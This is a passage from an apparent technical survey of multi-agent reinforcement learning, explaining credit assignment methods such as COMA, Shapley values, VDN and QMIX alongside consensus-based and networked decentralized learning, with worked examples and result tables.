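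In the original experiments on four StarCraft battles, COMA won 47% to 87% of games on average, 4 to 10 percentage points more than the best of the other actor-critic methods. It did much worse in later experiments. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) found that even independent Q-learning significantly outperformed COMA on a larger set of StarCraft battles. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Xie (2025) tested COMA on 11 tasks, and it won at most 7% of games on any of them.

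The critic may be part of the reason. Credit is estimated as the difference between two predicted returns, and the true difference can be much smaller than the prediction errors. If two actions have true returns of 101 and 100 and the critic predicts 98 and 103, both predictions are within 3% of the true value, but the critic ranks the worse action higher.

Moghaddasi measured this directly by replaying saved moments of a fire to the end with each of an agent's 20 possible actions. Four trained COMA-style critics explained about 90% of the variance in the team's return, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay. They also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, despite their different abilities. Agents that learned from such a critic did no better than agents with the shared reward. (Even 256 replays per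 action left too much noise to tell which ranking was correct.)

This happens because, at each moment, the critic trains only on the return that followed the action taken. Its estimates for the other 19 actions have to come from other situations. A designer who uses COMA should therefore check the credit directly, if possible by replaying a few saved states. Accurate predictions of the team's return don't guarantee accurate credit, and nearly identical rankings for very different agents are a warning sign.

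### Shapley values

Unlike difference rewards, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory always divides the whole team reward among the agents. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the reward rises when it joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq\mathcal N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right].$$

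$\mathcal N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, and $v(C)$ is the team's reward if the agents in $C$ take their chosen actions and the others take their defaults. If all three agents choose to push and are added to $C$ one at a time, the reward rises from 0 to 10 when the second is added. Each agent is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 10/3.

| Agents pushing | Team reward | Difference reward: pusher, idle | COMA at 50%: pusher, idle | Shapley value: pusher, idle |
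|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0, – | 0, – | 10/3, – |
| 2 | 10 | 10, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | –, 0 | –, 0 | –, 0 |

The Shapley value gives equal credit to agents that contribute equally and none to an agent that adds nothing to any group. But this fair division can give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose the fuel for each push also reduces the team's reward by 1, so the team earns 8 if two agents push and 7 if all three do. When two others are already pushing, the third agent's difference reward for pushing is $7-8=-1$, so it correctly stops. Its Shapley value is $10/3-1\approx2.33$ if it pushes and 0 if it doesn't, so an agent that maximizes its Shapley value keeps pushing. This is a likely cause when agents with Shapley credit keep doing work that the team would be better off without.

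The other problem is that an exact calculation needs the value of every possible group of agents. With $n$ agents there are $2^n$ groups, which means 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a billion for thirty. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains a network to estimate directly how much an agent adds to a group. The method learned faster than COMA and several other actor-critic methods in simulations of navigation, hunting and traffic.

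Wang and colleagues justify Shapley credit with a theorem on convex games, in which an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. In such games, Shapley credit gives every subgroup at least as much as it could earn on its own. The pushing example isn't convex, because the third pusher adds nothing. Any two agents could earn 10 on their own, but Shapley credit gives them only 6.67 in total when all three push.

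### Additive and monotonic value decomposition

Value decomposition needs no default action or simulator. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), by Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the joint value as a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_{i=1}^n Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

During training, the algorithm adds up the values of the agents' chosen actions and compares the sum with the usual Q-learning target. It calculates this target from the team reward, so no agent needs a reward of its own. It then adjusts all the $Q_i$ together to reduce the squared error.

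After training, each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. For this to work, the individual best actions must make up the joint action with the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\left(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\right).$$

Researchers call this the individual-global-max, or IGM, condition. A sum satisfies it because each agent can maximize its own term separately. The condition also reduces the computation needed for training. With ten agents and five actions each, finding the best joint action takes 50 look-ups instead of almost ten million.

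Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on two-player maze games, where it did better than independent learners and a central learner. With the central learner, one agent often learned to do nothing, because its exploration lowered the team reward once the other agent had learned something useful.

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues first published in 2018, replaces the sum with any function that never decreases when an agent's value rises:

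$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX combines the agents' values with a mixing network whose weights can't be negative. If we start from any joint action and switch the agents one at a time to their individual best actions, no switch can lower $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so QMIX also satisfies the IGM condition. Other networks calculate the weights from the full state, which lets the state affect $Q_{\text{tot}}$ in any way. The agents no longer need the mixing network or the full state once training ends.

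Rashid and colleagues show the difference in a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games both agents will play. The first always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to the second game estimates only 6.5 when both play B, so under VDN agent 1 chooses the first game. QMIX can represent the second game exactly, and it learned the correct value of 8. In their tests on 14 StarCraft battles, QMIX had the highest win rate overall.

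### When individual values can't express the best joint action

VDN and QMIX both have difficulty when an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time. Take the left/right game, in which two agents earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Under uniform data, where all four joint actions are equally common, the best additive fit in the least-squares sense is

$$\text{row average}+\text{column average}-\text{overall average}=0.5+0.5-0.5=0.5$$

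for every joint action. The values therefore express no preference at all, and more data doesn't help.

A monotonic function fits the table slightly better, but this doesn't guarantee a good choice. Two of its best fits are:

| Joint action | True reward | Additive fit | Monotonic fit 1 | Monotonic fit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (left, left) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (left, right) | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
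| (right, left) | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (right, right) | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both monotonic fits have a total squared error of 2/3, compared with 1 for the additive fit. In fit 1, both agents prefer left and receive a reward of 1. In fit 2, agent 1 prefers left and agent 2 prefers right, so they receive a reward of 0, although the network predicts 2/3.

The fit also depends on how the agents behave while collecting data. If 70% of the data comes from (left, left) and 10% from each of the other joint actions, the additive fit gives 0.91 for (left, left), 0.64 for each mismatch and 0.36 for (right, right). Both agents now prefer left. This helps them choose between equally good conventions, but in other games it can reinforce a bad habit. The most useful sign of a poor decomposition is a persistent gap between the predicted value of the agents' preferred joint action and the return they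 get from playing it.

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed QMIX's restriction on the weights. In one of their test games, the shared reward is 12 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the value of both agents playing A at −12 and chose a joint action with a reward of 0. The unrestricted version correctly learned the reward for every joint action and chose the best one. It used ε-greedy exploration, so most of its data came from the joint actions it currently estimated to be best.

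Hu and colleagues also present a proof that under nearly greedy exploration, learning moves away from any perfect fit that violates the IGM condition. This can't be right as stated, because the loss they analyze is a weighted sum of squared errors. That loss is never negative and is zero at every perfect fit, so each perfect fit is a minimum rather than an unstable point. Their experiments are better evidence. The unrestricted method also beat QMIX in StarCraft and simulated football, though in those tests it included a different learning target and an extra reward for exploring new states.

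### Teams that act one after another

In many language-model teams, the agents act in a fixed order and see what earlier agents did. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend the Aristocrat utility to this case. Agent $k$'s credit is the change in the expected team reward $R$ due to its action:

$$A_k=\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb E[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}].$$

Suppose the three agents in the pushing example act in order, and each pushes with probability 0.5. Before anyone acts, the expected reward is 5. It rises to 7.5 when agent 1 pushes and to 10 when agent 2 does, so each gets a credit of 2.5. Agent 3 gets 0, because the team has already succeeded.

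COSAC estimates this credit without a critic or extra reward evaluations. It uses a form of linear regression to fit the rewards in a batch of attempts with a sum of one term per agent. It then samples how later agents might have responded to each action, and uses the fitted sum to estimate the resulting rewards. With 16 agents in a simple test problem, the squared error of the estimated credit was 30 times lower than when every agent received the team reward. On a Python coding task, language-model agents using COSAC lost 61% less reward during training than agents with undivided credit.

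An additive fit can assign credit incorrectly when contributions overlap. In the pushing example, it credits agent 3 with 2.5 for pushing even after the other two have pushed. Deshmukh and colleagues can reduce such errors by adding terms for pairs of agents, but they must then estimate many more numbers in the regression.

### Credit for individuals and groups

Zhao and Xie combine three baselines in a method called MACA. For each agent, they subtract a weighted average of the predicted returns when three different sets of agents redraw their actions:

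$$A_i=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\psi_1\,\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[Q]-\psi_2\,\mathbb E_{i}[Q]-\psi_3\,\mathbb E_{C_i}[Q],\qquad \psi_1+\psi_2+\psi_3=1.$$

In the first expectation, all the agents redraw their actions, as in MAPPO's advantage. In the second, only agent $i$ does, as in COMA. In the third, agent $i$ and the teammates most closely related to it do. The method identifies these teammates from the attention weights of its transformer critic. It learns the weights $\psi$ during training.

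This gives redundant agents some credit. Suppose each of the three agents pushes with probability 0.5, all three happen to push, and agent 1's group consists of agents 1 and 2. The three baselines are 5, 10 and 7.5. With equal weights, they average 7.5, so agent 1's advantage is $10-7.5=2.5$, compared with 0 under COMA. None of the baselines depends on agent $i$'s own action, so they don't bias its policy update.

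The table shows some of the win rates, in percent, averaged over five runs. The first three tasks are from SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft challenge with more randomness.

| Task | MACA | MAPPO | IPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 10 vs 10 | 75.8 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 0.5 |
| Terran, 10 vs 10 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 2.5 |
| Zerg, 10 vs 10 | 62.9 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 marines vs 6 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 0.9 |
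| 25 marines vs 25 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |

The transformer alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the Protoss task, MACA won 55.8% of games with only the baseline in which all agents redraw their actions, about the same as MAPPO. With only COMA's baseline, it won 0.3%. But removing COMA's baseline from the combination lowered the win rate from 75.8% to 61.9%, so it helped only as part of the combination.

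### When local credit follows the team score

Credit assignment is harder if the team learns only at the end of an episode whether it succeeded. The algorithm then has to divide one outcome among both agents and time steps. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called IMAP, which learns two functions for each agent: $q_i$, a value for its observation and action, and $v_i$, a value for its observation alone. If $q_{i,t}$ and $v_{i,t}$ are the values of these functions at step $t$, the local reward and the learned team reward are

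$$r_{i,t}=q_{i,t}-\gamma\,v_{i,t+1},\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_i\alpha_i r_{i,t},$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are learned, can't be negative and add up to 1. Training repeats three steps:

1. The team plays complete episodes.
2. The algorithm compares pairs of episodes and adjusts the functions so that the one with the better outcome gets a higher total of learned team rewards.
3. Each agent improves its policy using its own local rewards, and a central critic learns from the learned team reward.

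An agent that learns from its own local rewards ignores how its actions affect its teammates' rewards. Bui and colleagues work out when this is harmless. If we add up teammate $j$'s discounted local rewards over an episode of $H$ steps, with $v_j$ set to zero at the end, the terms rearrange to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{j,t}=q_{j,0}+\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^t(q_{j,t}-v_{j,t}).$$

Agent $i$'s first action can't affect $q_{j,0}$, because teammate $j$ acts at the same time. It can affect the later differences between $q_j$ and $v_j$ only by changing the states in which $j$ acts. If the average difference under $j$'s policy is the same in every state, agent $i$ can't change it, and its local rewards give the right direction for improving the team score.

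If the average difference varies between states by at most $\varepsilon$ for every agent, the error in the policy update is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^t.$$

This error is the largest mistake in the predicted improvement for a policy change of a standard size. For $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about $4.3\varepsilon$ for ten steps and $31\varepsilon$ for 100, with no separate factor for the number of agents. It applies only to updates that use complete returns, but the experiments used a common approximation that gives later rewards less weight. The bound also concerns the learned team score, which may differ from the true objective. Local credit may therefore be misleading when $q_i-v_i$ varies a lot between states, and the learned score can still be wrong even when it varies little.

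The experiments separate the benefit of learning a reward for every step from the benefit of local credit. All methods in the table received only the final outcome. The first two rows give win rates in percent, and the last two give returns in simulated robot tasks.

| Task | MAPPO | MAPPO with a directly learned team reward | IMAP, same advantage for all agents | IMAP with local credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
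| Protoss, 10 vs 10 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Zerg, 5 vs 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 38.5 | 42.1 |
| Hopper | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| Reacher | −489 | −358 | −317 | −182 |

In the nine StarCraft scenarios, most of the improvement came from the learned team reward. Local credit raised the average win rate in all nine, but by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. It helped more in the robot tasks. In Hopper, for example, IMAP did better than the directly learned team reward only when the agents also received local credit.

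## Learning from local rewards by exchanging estimates with neighbors

Credit assignment divides a known team reward among the agents. With local rewards, each agent already knows its own part, but perhaps no one measures the total. If the agents run Q-learning separately on their local rewards, they learn different value functions and may choose actions that don't fit together. They can avoid this by averaging their value estimates with their neighbors' while they learn.

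### The networked model

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) calls this setting a networked multi-agent Markov decision process. Every agent observes the full state and the joint action, but only agent $i$ observes its reward $r_i$. A communication graph links any two agents that can exchange messages, and the links may change over time. The team objective is the long-run average of $\bar r=\frac1N\sum_i r_i$.

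Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, give the example of a building with temperature sensors in many places. Each sensor's cost could be the squared difference between the temperature it measures and the target, and the building's objective would be the average of these costs.

A central computer could collect and average these costs, but battery-powered sensors may not have enough energy to report every cost over a long distance, and each added sensor sends the computer more messages to handle. If the computer fails, all learning stops. The designer may also want to keep the objective private. Lee and colleagues suggest giving each agent only part of the reward function, so that no agent knows the whole design criterion.

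### Averaging with neighbors

In a consensus algorithm, each agent starts with a number $x_i$ and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbors' numbers:

$$x_i\leftarrow\sum_j w_{ij}x_j,\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero unless $j$ is agent $i$ itself or one of its neighbors.

Suppose three agents stand on a line and hold the numbers 3, 0 and 0. Agents 1 and 3 can communicate only with agent 2. Under the simplest rule, each agent averages its own number with its neighbors' numbers, giving each equal weight. Agent 1 averages 3 and 0 to get 1.5, agent 2 averages all three numbers to get 1, and agent 3 stays at 0.

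Another rule uses Metropolis weights. Two neighbors $i$ and $j$ give each other's number the weight $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where agent $i$ has $d_i$ neighbors. Each agent gives the remaining weight to its own number. On this line, both links have weight 1/3.

| Round | Equal weights | Metropolis weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1.5, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1.25, 0.83, 0.5 | 1.67, 1, 0.33 |
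| 3 | 1.04, 0.86, 0.67 | 1.44, 1, 0.56 |
| Limit | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 1 |

The agents reach agreement under both rules, but only the Metropolis weights lead to the true average of 1. With equal weights, agents 1 and 3 each give agent 2's number a weight of 1/2, while agent 2 gives each of theirs only 1/3. Each round leaves $2x_1+3x_2+2x_3$ unchanged at its starting value of 6, so the agents must settle at 6/7. The Metropolis weights leave the sum $x_1+x_2+x_3$ unchanged. Equal weights bring the agents together faster in this example, so quick agreement doesn't mean that they have found the true average.

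If agents use equal weights when learning from rewards, they maximize $(2r_1+3r_2+2r_3)/7$ instead of the average reward. Suppose joint action A gives rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and B gives 0, 2.5 and 0. A is better for the team because its total reward is 3, compared with 2.5 for B. But the agents learn a value of 0.86 for A and 1.07 for B, so they choose B.

To avoid this, the weights that all agents give to any one agent's number must also add up to 1 ($\sum_i w_{ij}=1$ for every $j$). Equal weights on the line fail this condition, since they give agent 2 a total of 4/3 and the other agents 5/6 each. Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, require the condition to hold at every step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues require it only on average, which allows for random link failures, and name Metropolis weights as one suitable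 choice. The rule Kar and colleagues use always meets the condition, because the two agents on a link give each other the same weight.

However, the survey by Lee and colleagues presents two of these algorithms with equal weights. On a connected network, equal weights meet the condition only if all agents have the same number of neighbors, as in a ring. A designer who implements the survey's formulas on any other network should replace the weights.

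### Evaluating a fixed policy

Rewards keep arriving during training, so agents have to average and learn at the same time. Doan and colleagues study this for temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy. Each agent approximates the state value by $\theta_i^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $K$ features of the state and $\theta_i$ contains the agent's $K$ weights. The update is

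$$\theta_i\leftarrow\sum_j w_{ij}\theta_j+\alpha\left[r_i+\gamma\,\theta_i^\top\phi(s')-\theta_i^\top\phi(s)\right]\phi(s).$$

The sum brings the agents' estimates closer together, and the rest adjusts each estimate using the agent's own reward. Agents send their neighbors $\theta_i$ but not their rewards.

With a constant step size, these two effects never fully balance. Suppose there is one state, $\gamma=0$, and the agents on the line always receive the rewards 3, 0 and 0. With Metropolis weights and $\alpha=0.1$, their estimates settle at 1.39, 0.91 and 0.70. The average is exactly 1, but the agents still disagree because each keeps learning from its own reward. With $\alpha=0.01$, the estimates settle at 1.05, 0.99 and 0.96.

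Doan and colleagues prove bounds with the same pattern. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the squared error of the values falls in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps, down to a floor proportional to $\alpha$. With a step size of $1/\sqrt{k+1}$, it falls to zero roughly as fast as $\ln k/\sqrt k$.

Both bounds also grow with $1/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the factor by which disagreement shrinks per round on a fixed network. For Metropolis weights on a line, $1/(1-\delta)$ is 3 for three agents, about 31 for ten and about 3,040 for a hundred, because information moves along the line one agent at a time. So local rewards alone don't ensure the logarithmic growth that Bagnell and Ng proved for a designer who can use all the agents' data.

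The proof assumes that the links that work at some point within each period of a fixed length together connect all the agents, though they don't all have to work at the same time. It also assumes that each sample is drawn independently from the policy's long-run distribution of states, whereas successive samples in a single continuous run depend on each other.

### Distributed Q-learning

Kar and colleagues use the same idea to find an optimal policy. They minimize costs, but in terms of rewards their update for the current state and joint action is

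$$Q_i(s,\mathbf a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,\mathbf a)-\beta\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\left[Q_i(s,\mathbf a)-Q_j(s,\mathbf a)\right]+\alpha\left[r_i+\gamma\max_{\mathbf b}Q_i(s',\mathbf b)-Q_i(s,\mathbf a)\right],$$

where $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbors. Without the $\beta$ term, this is ordinary Q-learning on a local reward.

Averaging during learning avoids the error of adding up finished tables. In the earlier example, two agents that learned separately overvalued joint action A because each expected to receive the 10 in the next state. If they average as they learn, both learn that either choice in that state is worth an average of 5. With $\gamma=0.9$, they value A at 4.5, less than the 6 that each gets immediately from B, so they correctly choose B.

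Kar and colleagues prove that every agent's table converges with probability 1 to the optimal values for the average reward. The main conditions are:

- Every combination of state and action occurs infinitely often.
- The network is connected on average. Links may fail at random, and the network may even be disconnected at every single step.
- Messages that arrive are exact, without noise or rounding.
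- Both step sizes shrink, but $\alpha$ shrinks faster than $\beta$, so that averaging eventually dominates.

For example, if $\alpha=a/k$ and $\beta=a/k^{1/4}$ at the $k$-th visit to an entry, then $\beta$ is 1,000 times as large as $\alpha$ after 10,000 visits.

In the original model, a remote controller chooses the actions and the agents only observe the costs. The same update works if the agents choose the joint action themselves, as in the survey by Lee and colleagues. Each agent then needs a table of all joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents still need a way to break ties when they act.

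### The networked actor-critic

Zhang, Yang and colleagues avoid the large table by learning a policy for each agent, along with a critic that has far fewer weights than the table has entries. At each step, agent $i$ does the following:

1. It updates $\mu_i$, a running average of its own rewards.
2. It calculates the error $\delta_i=r_i-\mu_i+Q(s',\mathbf a';\omega_i)-Q(s,\mathbf a;\omega_i)$ and uses it to adjust its critic weights $\omega_i$. Subtracting $\mu_i$ takes the place of discounting, because the objective is the average reward per step.
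3. It estimates the advantage of its own action and adjusts its policy.
4. It sends the adjusted critic weights to its neighbors and replaces its own with a weighted average.

The advantage in step 3 has the same form as in COMA, but each agent calculates it with its own critic. Agents never send their policies. To improve the team objective, an agent needs only the value of the joint action to the team and the probabilities in its own policy.

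If the policies stay fixed, all the critics converge to the weights that TD learning would find from the average reward $\bar r$. If the policies change, they converge to a point where the estimated policy gradient no longer moves them. This point is close to a local optimum of the team objective if the critics are accurate.

The proof assumes bounded rewards, a critic that is linear in its weights, policies that give every action a positive probability, and smaller update steps for the policies than for the critics. It also assumes that, under any policy, the agents can reach every state from every other state and do not cycle through the states periodically.

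A second version uses a state value, which doesn't depend on the joint action. An agent's own reward then no longer gives a valid advantage for the team, so the agents also learn a model of the average reward, $\bar R(s,\mathbf a)$, and exchange its weights too. They use the model's prediction instead of their own reward when they update their policies.

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies the averaging step to MADDPG, a deep actor-critic method. Each agent stores only its own observations, actions and rewards in its replay buffer. The convergence proof for linear critics doesn't cover deep actor-critic methods, partly because averaging the weights of two neural networks generally doesn't average their predictions.

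### Communication, privacy and faulty agents

In distributed TD learning and the networked actor-critic, agents send all the critic's weights over every link at each step. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* proposes reducing this communication by having agents exchange only their rewards.

According to the 2025 paper's analysis, exchanging rewards requires sending on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ values for an accuracy of $\epsilon$, compared with $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for an earlier method that exchanges $d$ critic weights. With 1,000 weights and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 100 values instead of 2,300, ignoring constant factors. With $\epsilon=0.01$, exchanging rewards requires more values than the earlier method, 10,000 compared with 4,600. The policies converge to the neighborhood of a stationary point, where the policy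 gradient is zero, at a rate of $1/T$ over $T$ updates.

Exchanging rewards also requires several rounds of messages before each update. On the three-agent line with Metropolis weights, agents with rewards of 3, 0 and 0 need 13 rounds before all of their estimates are within 0.01 of the average. Methods that exchange critic weights need only one round per update, because they keep averaging throughout training.

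Exchanging weights instead of rewards doesn't guarantee privacy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe their method as private because agents don't have to send their rewards or policies, but a neighbor may still be able to work out the rewards. Suppose agents use distributed TD learning on the line, with one state, $\gamma=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Agent 1 sends an estimate of 1.20 while agent 2 holds 0.90. Agent 2 can compute that averaging alone would move agent 1 to $\frac23\times1.20+\frac13\times0.90=1.10$. If agent 1's next message is 1.28, the update from its own reward must have added 0.18. Agent 2 can then solve $0.1\times(r_1-1.20)=0.18$ to get $r_1=3$. This is harder if agent 1 has other neighbors whose messages agent 2 can't see.

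Removing the central computer also doesn't make the team safe from faulty agents. If agent 3 on the line gets stuck and sends 10 in every round, agents 1 and 2 keep averaging toward it until they also hold 10, whatever numbers they started with. If agent 2 stops communicating instead, agents 1 and 3 lose contact and each can learn only from its own reward. Zhang, Yang and colleagues list robustness to malicious attacks as an advantage of their approach, but their convergence theorems assume that every agent follows the algorithm.

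### When influence fades with distance

All the methods so far assume that every agent sees the full state and the joint action, which is unrealistic for a large network. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) relaxes this assumption for problems where agents directly affect only their neighbors.

In their model, each agent has its own state $s_i$ and chooses its action based on $s_i$ alone. Its next state depends only on its current state, its action, and its neighbors' current states, and its reward depends only on its own state and action. One of their examples is an epidemic on a network, where each node's risk of infection depends on its neighbors and on its own protective measures.

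Let $Q_i$ be the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s own rewards under the current policies. It depends on the states and actions of the whole network, but distant agents matter little. A change can travel only one link per step, so a change more than $\kappa$ links away can't affect agent $i$'s reward until step $\kappa+1$. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, such a change alters $Q_i$ by at most

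$$\sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bar r=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

This bound needs no further assumptions, but it is weak when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Influence fades faster if the dependence of each agent's state and action on where the network started shrinks by a factor $\mu$ per step. The effect of a distant change then falls in proportion to $(\gamma\mu)^{\kappa+1}$. The table shows both bounds for $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 10. The last column assumes $\mu=0.5$ and sets the constant in the mixing condition to 1.

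| Distance $\kappa$ | Any network of this kind | Fast mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.0006 |

Agents can therefore ignore everything more than $\kappa$ links away at little cost if influence fades quickly. The algorithm, Scalable Actor Critic, repeats three steps:

1. The agents keep their policies fixed for a while. Each one uses TD learning on its own reward to estimate $\hat Q_i$, a table that covers only the states and actions of agents within $\kappa$ links.
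2. Each agent collects the current values of $\hat Q_j$ from all agents $j$ within $\kappa$ links and adds them up.
3. It uses this sum, divided by the number of agents, to make its own good actions more likely.

The agents don't use a consensus step, because each agent's table refers to its own reward. Adding the tables is correct because they all evaluate the same joint policy, whereas in Q-learning on separate rewards each agent assumes that the others will act for its benefit.

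The tables can be much smaller than a full table. With two states and two actions per agent and $\kappa=2$, each table covers at most five agents if the agents are arranged in a line, and has at most $4^5=1{,}024$ entries, however long the line is. On a grid, each table covers up to 13 agents and has up to about 67 million entries. If every agent is a neighbor of every other, each table is as large as the full one.

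Qu and colleagues prove that, after $M$ policy updates, the average squared size of the policy gradient is at most a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt M$ plus

$$\frac{12L^2c\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^5}\,\rho^{\kappa+1}.$$

$L$ bounds how sensitive the policies are to their parameters, and $c$ and $\rho$ describe how influence fades. The theorem assumes that each neighborhood keeps visiting all its state-action combinations and that the gradient changes smoothly. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ is 100,000 for $\gamma=0.9$. With $L=1$ and the fast-mixing values from the table, the bound does not fall below 1 until $\kappa=19$. It therefore describes how the error shrinks but is too loose for choosing $\kappa$ in practice.

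Experiments give a better idea of a useful distance. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 8 to 64 machines that each decide whether to carry out maintenance. It used a linear critic with a limited number of features instead of a tabular one. The table shows the average reward per machine on lines of machines.

| Critic | $\kappa=1$ | $\kappa=3$ |
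|---|---|---|
| 16 features | 0.676 | 0.392 |
| 32 features | about 0.676 | about 0.676 |

Using information from more than one link away did not help, and it reduced the reward when the critic had too few features to represent the larger neighborhood. On grids, critics with $\kappa=2$ or 3 needed 64 features to match those with $\kappa=1$. On lines, a full table trained with the same amount of experience never exceeded 0.369. For a problem like this one, it makes sense to start with $\kappa=1$ and increase it only if the critic's predictions remain poor.

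These experiments and the accompanying theory use the long-run average reward, which has no discount to make influence fade. Zhang, Shi and colleagues therefore assume that the total influence on each agent's next state, from its neighbors and from its own state and action, is less than 1. A deterministic system violates this condition if an agent's own action can change its next state, because that action alone has an influence of 1.

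### Getting stuck at a worse joint policy

As in the climbing game, agents that update their policies separately can get stuck even with exact values. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show how this depends on the starting policies, using a game in which two agents earn 2 if both play a, 1 if both play b and 0 otherwise. If they play a with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

$$J=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p-q+3pq.$$

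Agent 1 gains from raising $p$ only if $3q-1>0$, that is, if agent 2 plays action a more than a third of the time. If both start below a third, they move toward always playing b and get stuck at a reward of 1. Distributed Q-learning would find the reward of 2 because it compares joint actions directly, but it needs the exponentially large table. The networked actor-critic needs much less memory but guarantees only a local result.

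When agents don't see the full state, a zero gradient may not even mean that each agent is doing its best given the others' policies. In another example, an agent that can't observe a hidden state chooses between two actions. If it chooses them equally often, its gradient is zero and its average reward is 2/3, but choosing one of them a quarter of the time would give 10/13. The agent is unlikely to stay there in practice, because equal probabilities give the lowest possible average reward and any random error in its updates would move it away. The bad convention in the two-agent game is more serious, since small errors don't help the agents leave it.

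For learning without full information, Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that the squared gradient approaches zero, apart from errors caused by the critic's features and the limited neighborhood. With shrinking step sizes, the guaranteed rate is slower than $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the part that approaches zero can take more than 16 times as many steps.

They also prove convergence to a global optimum of a different objective, which adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random each agent's policy is. A large enough bonus removes the bad local optima. The gap to the best value of the new objective then shrinks about as fast as $\ln T/\sqrt T$, apart from the same two errors. The proof also assumes that every action keeps at least a certain probability throughout training.

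The bonus can greatly reduce the team's reward. In the two-agent game, a bonus weight of 0.75 is enough to leave only one optimum. Each agent then plays action a about 91% of the time, and the team earns 1.66 on average instead of 2. With a weight of 2, each agent plays action a only about 60% of the time, and the team earns 0.88, less than the 1 it would get by always playing action b.

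## Learning from local rewards alone, and mixing in the team reward

Agents that average their estimates with neighbors can learn what a joint action is worth to the team, even though each sees only its own reward. If they exchange nothing, agent $i$ can estimate only its own return,

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\right].$$

Jiang and colleagues point out that when each agent learns from its local reward alone, the cooperative problem becomes a general-sum game, in which different agents usually have different best joint policies. Learning therefore has the weaker goal of reaching a Nash equilibrium.

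The two routers that could relay each other's packets showed how bad an equilibrium can be for the team. The table gives the same game with 1 added to every reward and with helping in place of relaying. Helping still costs the helper 1 and gives the other agent 3. Agent 1's reward comes first:

| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 helps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 doesn't help | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

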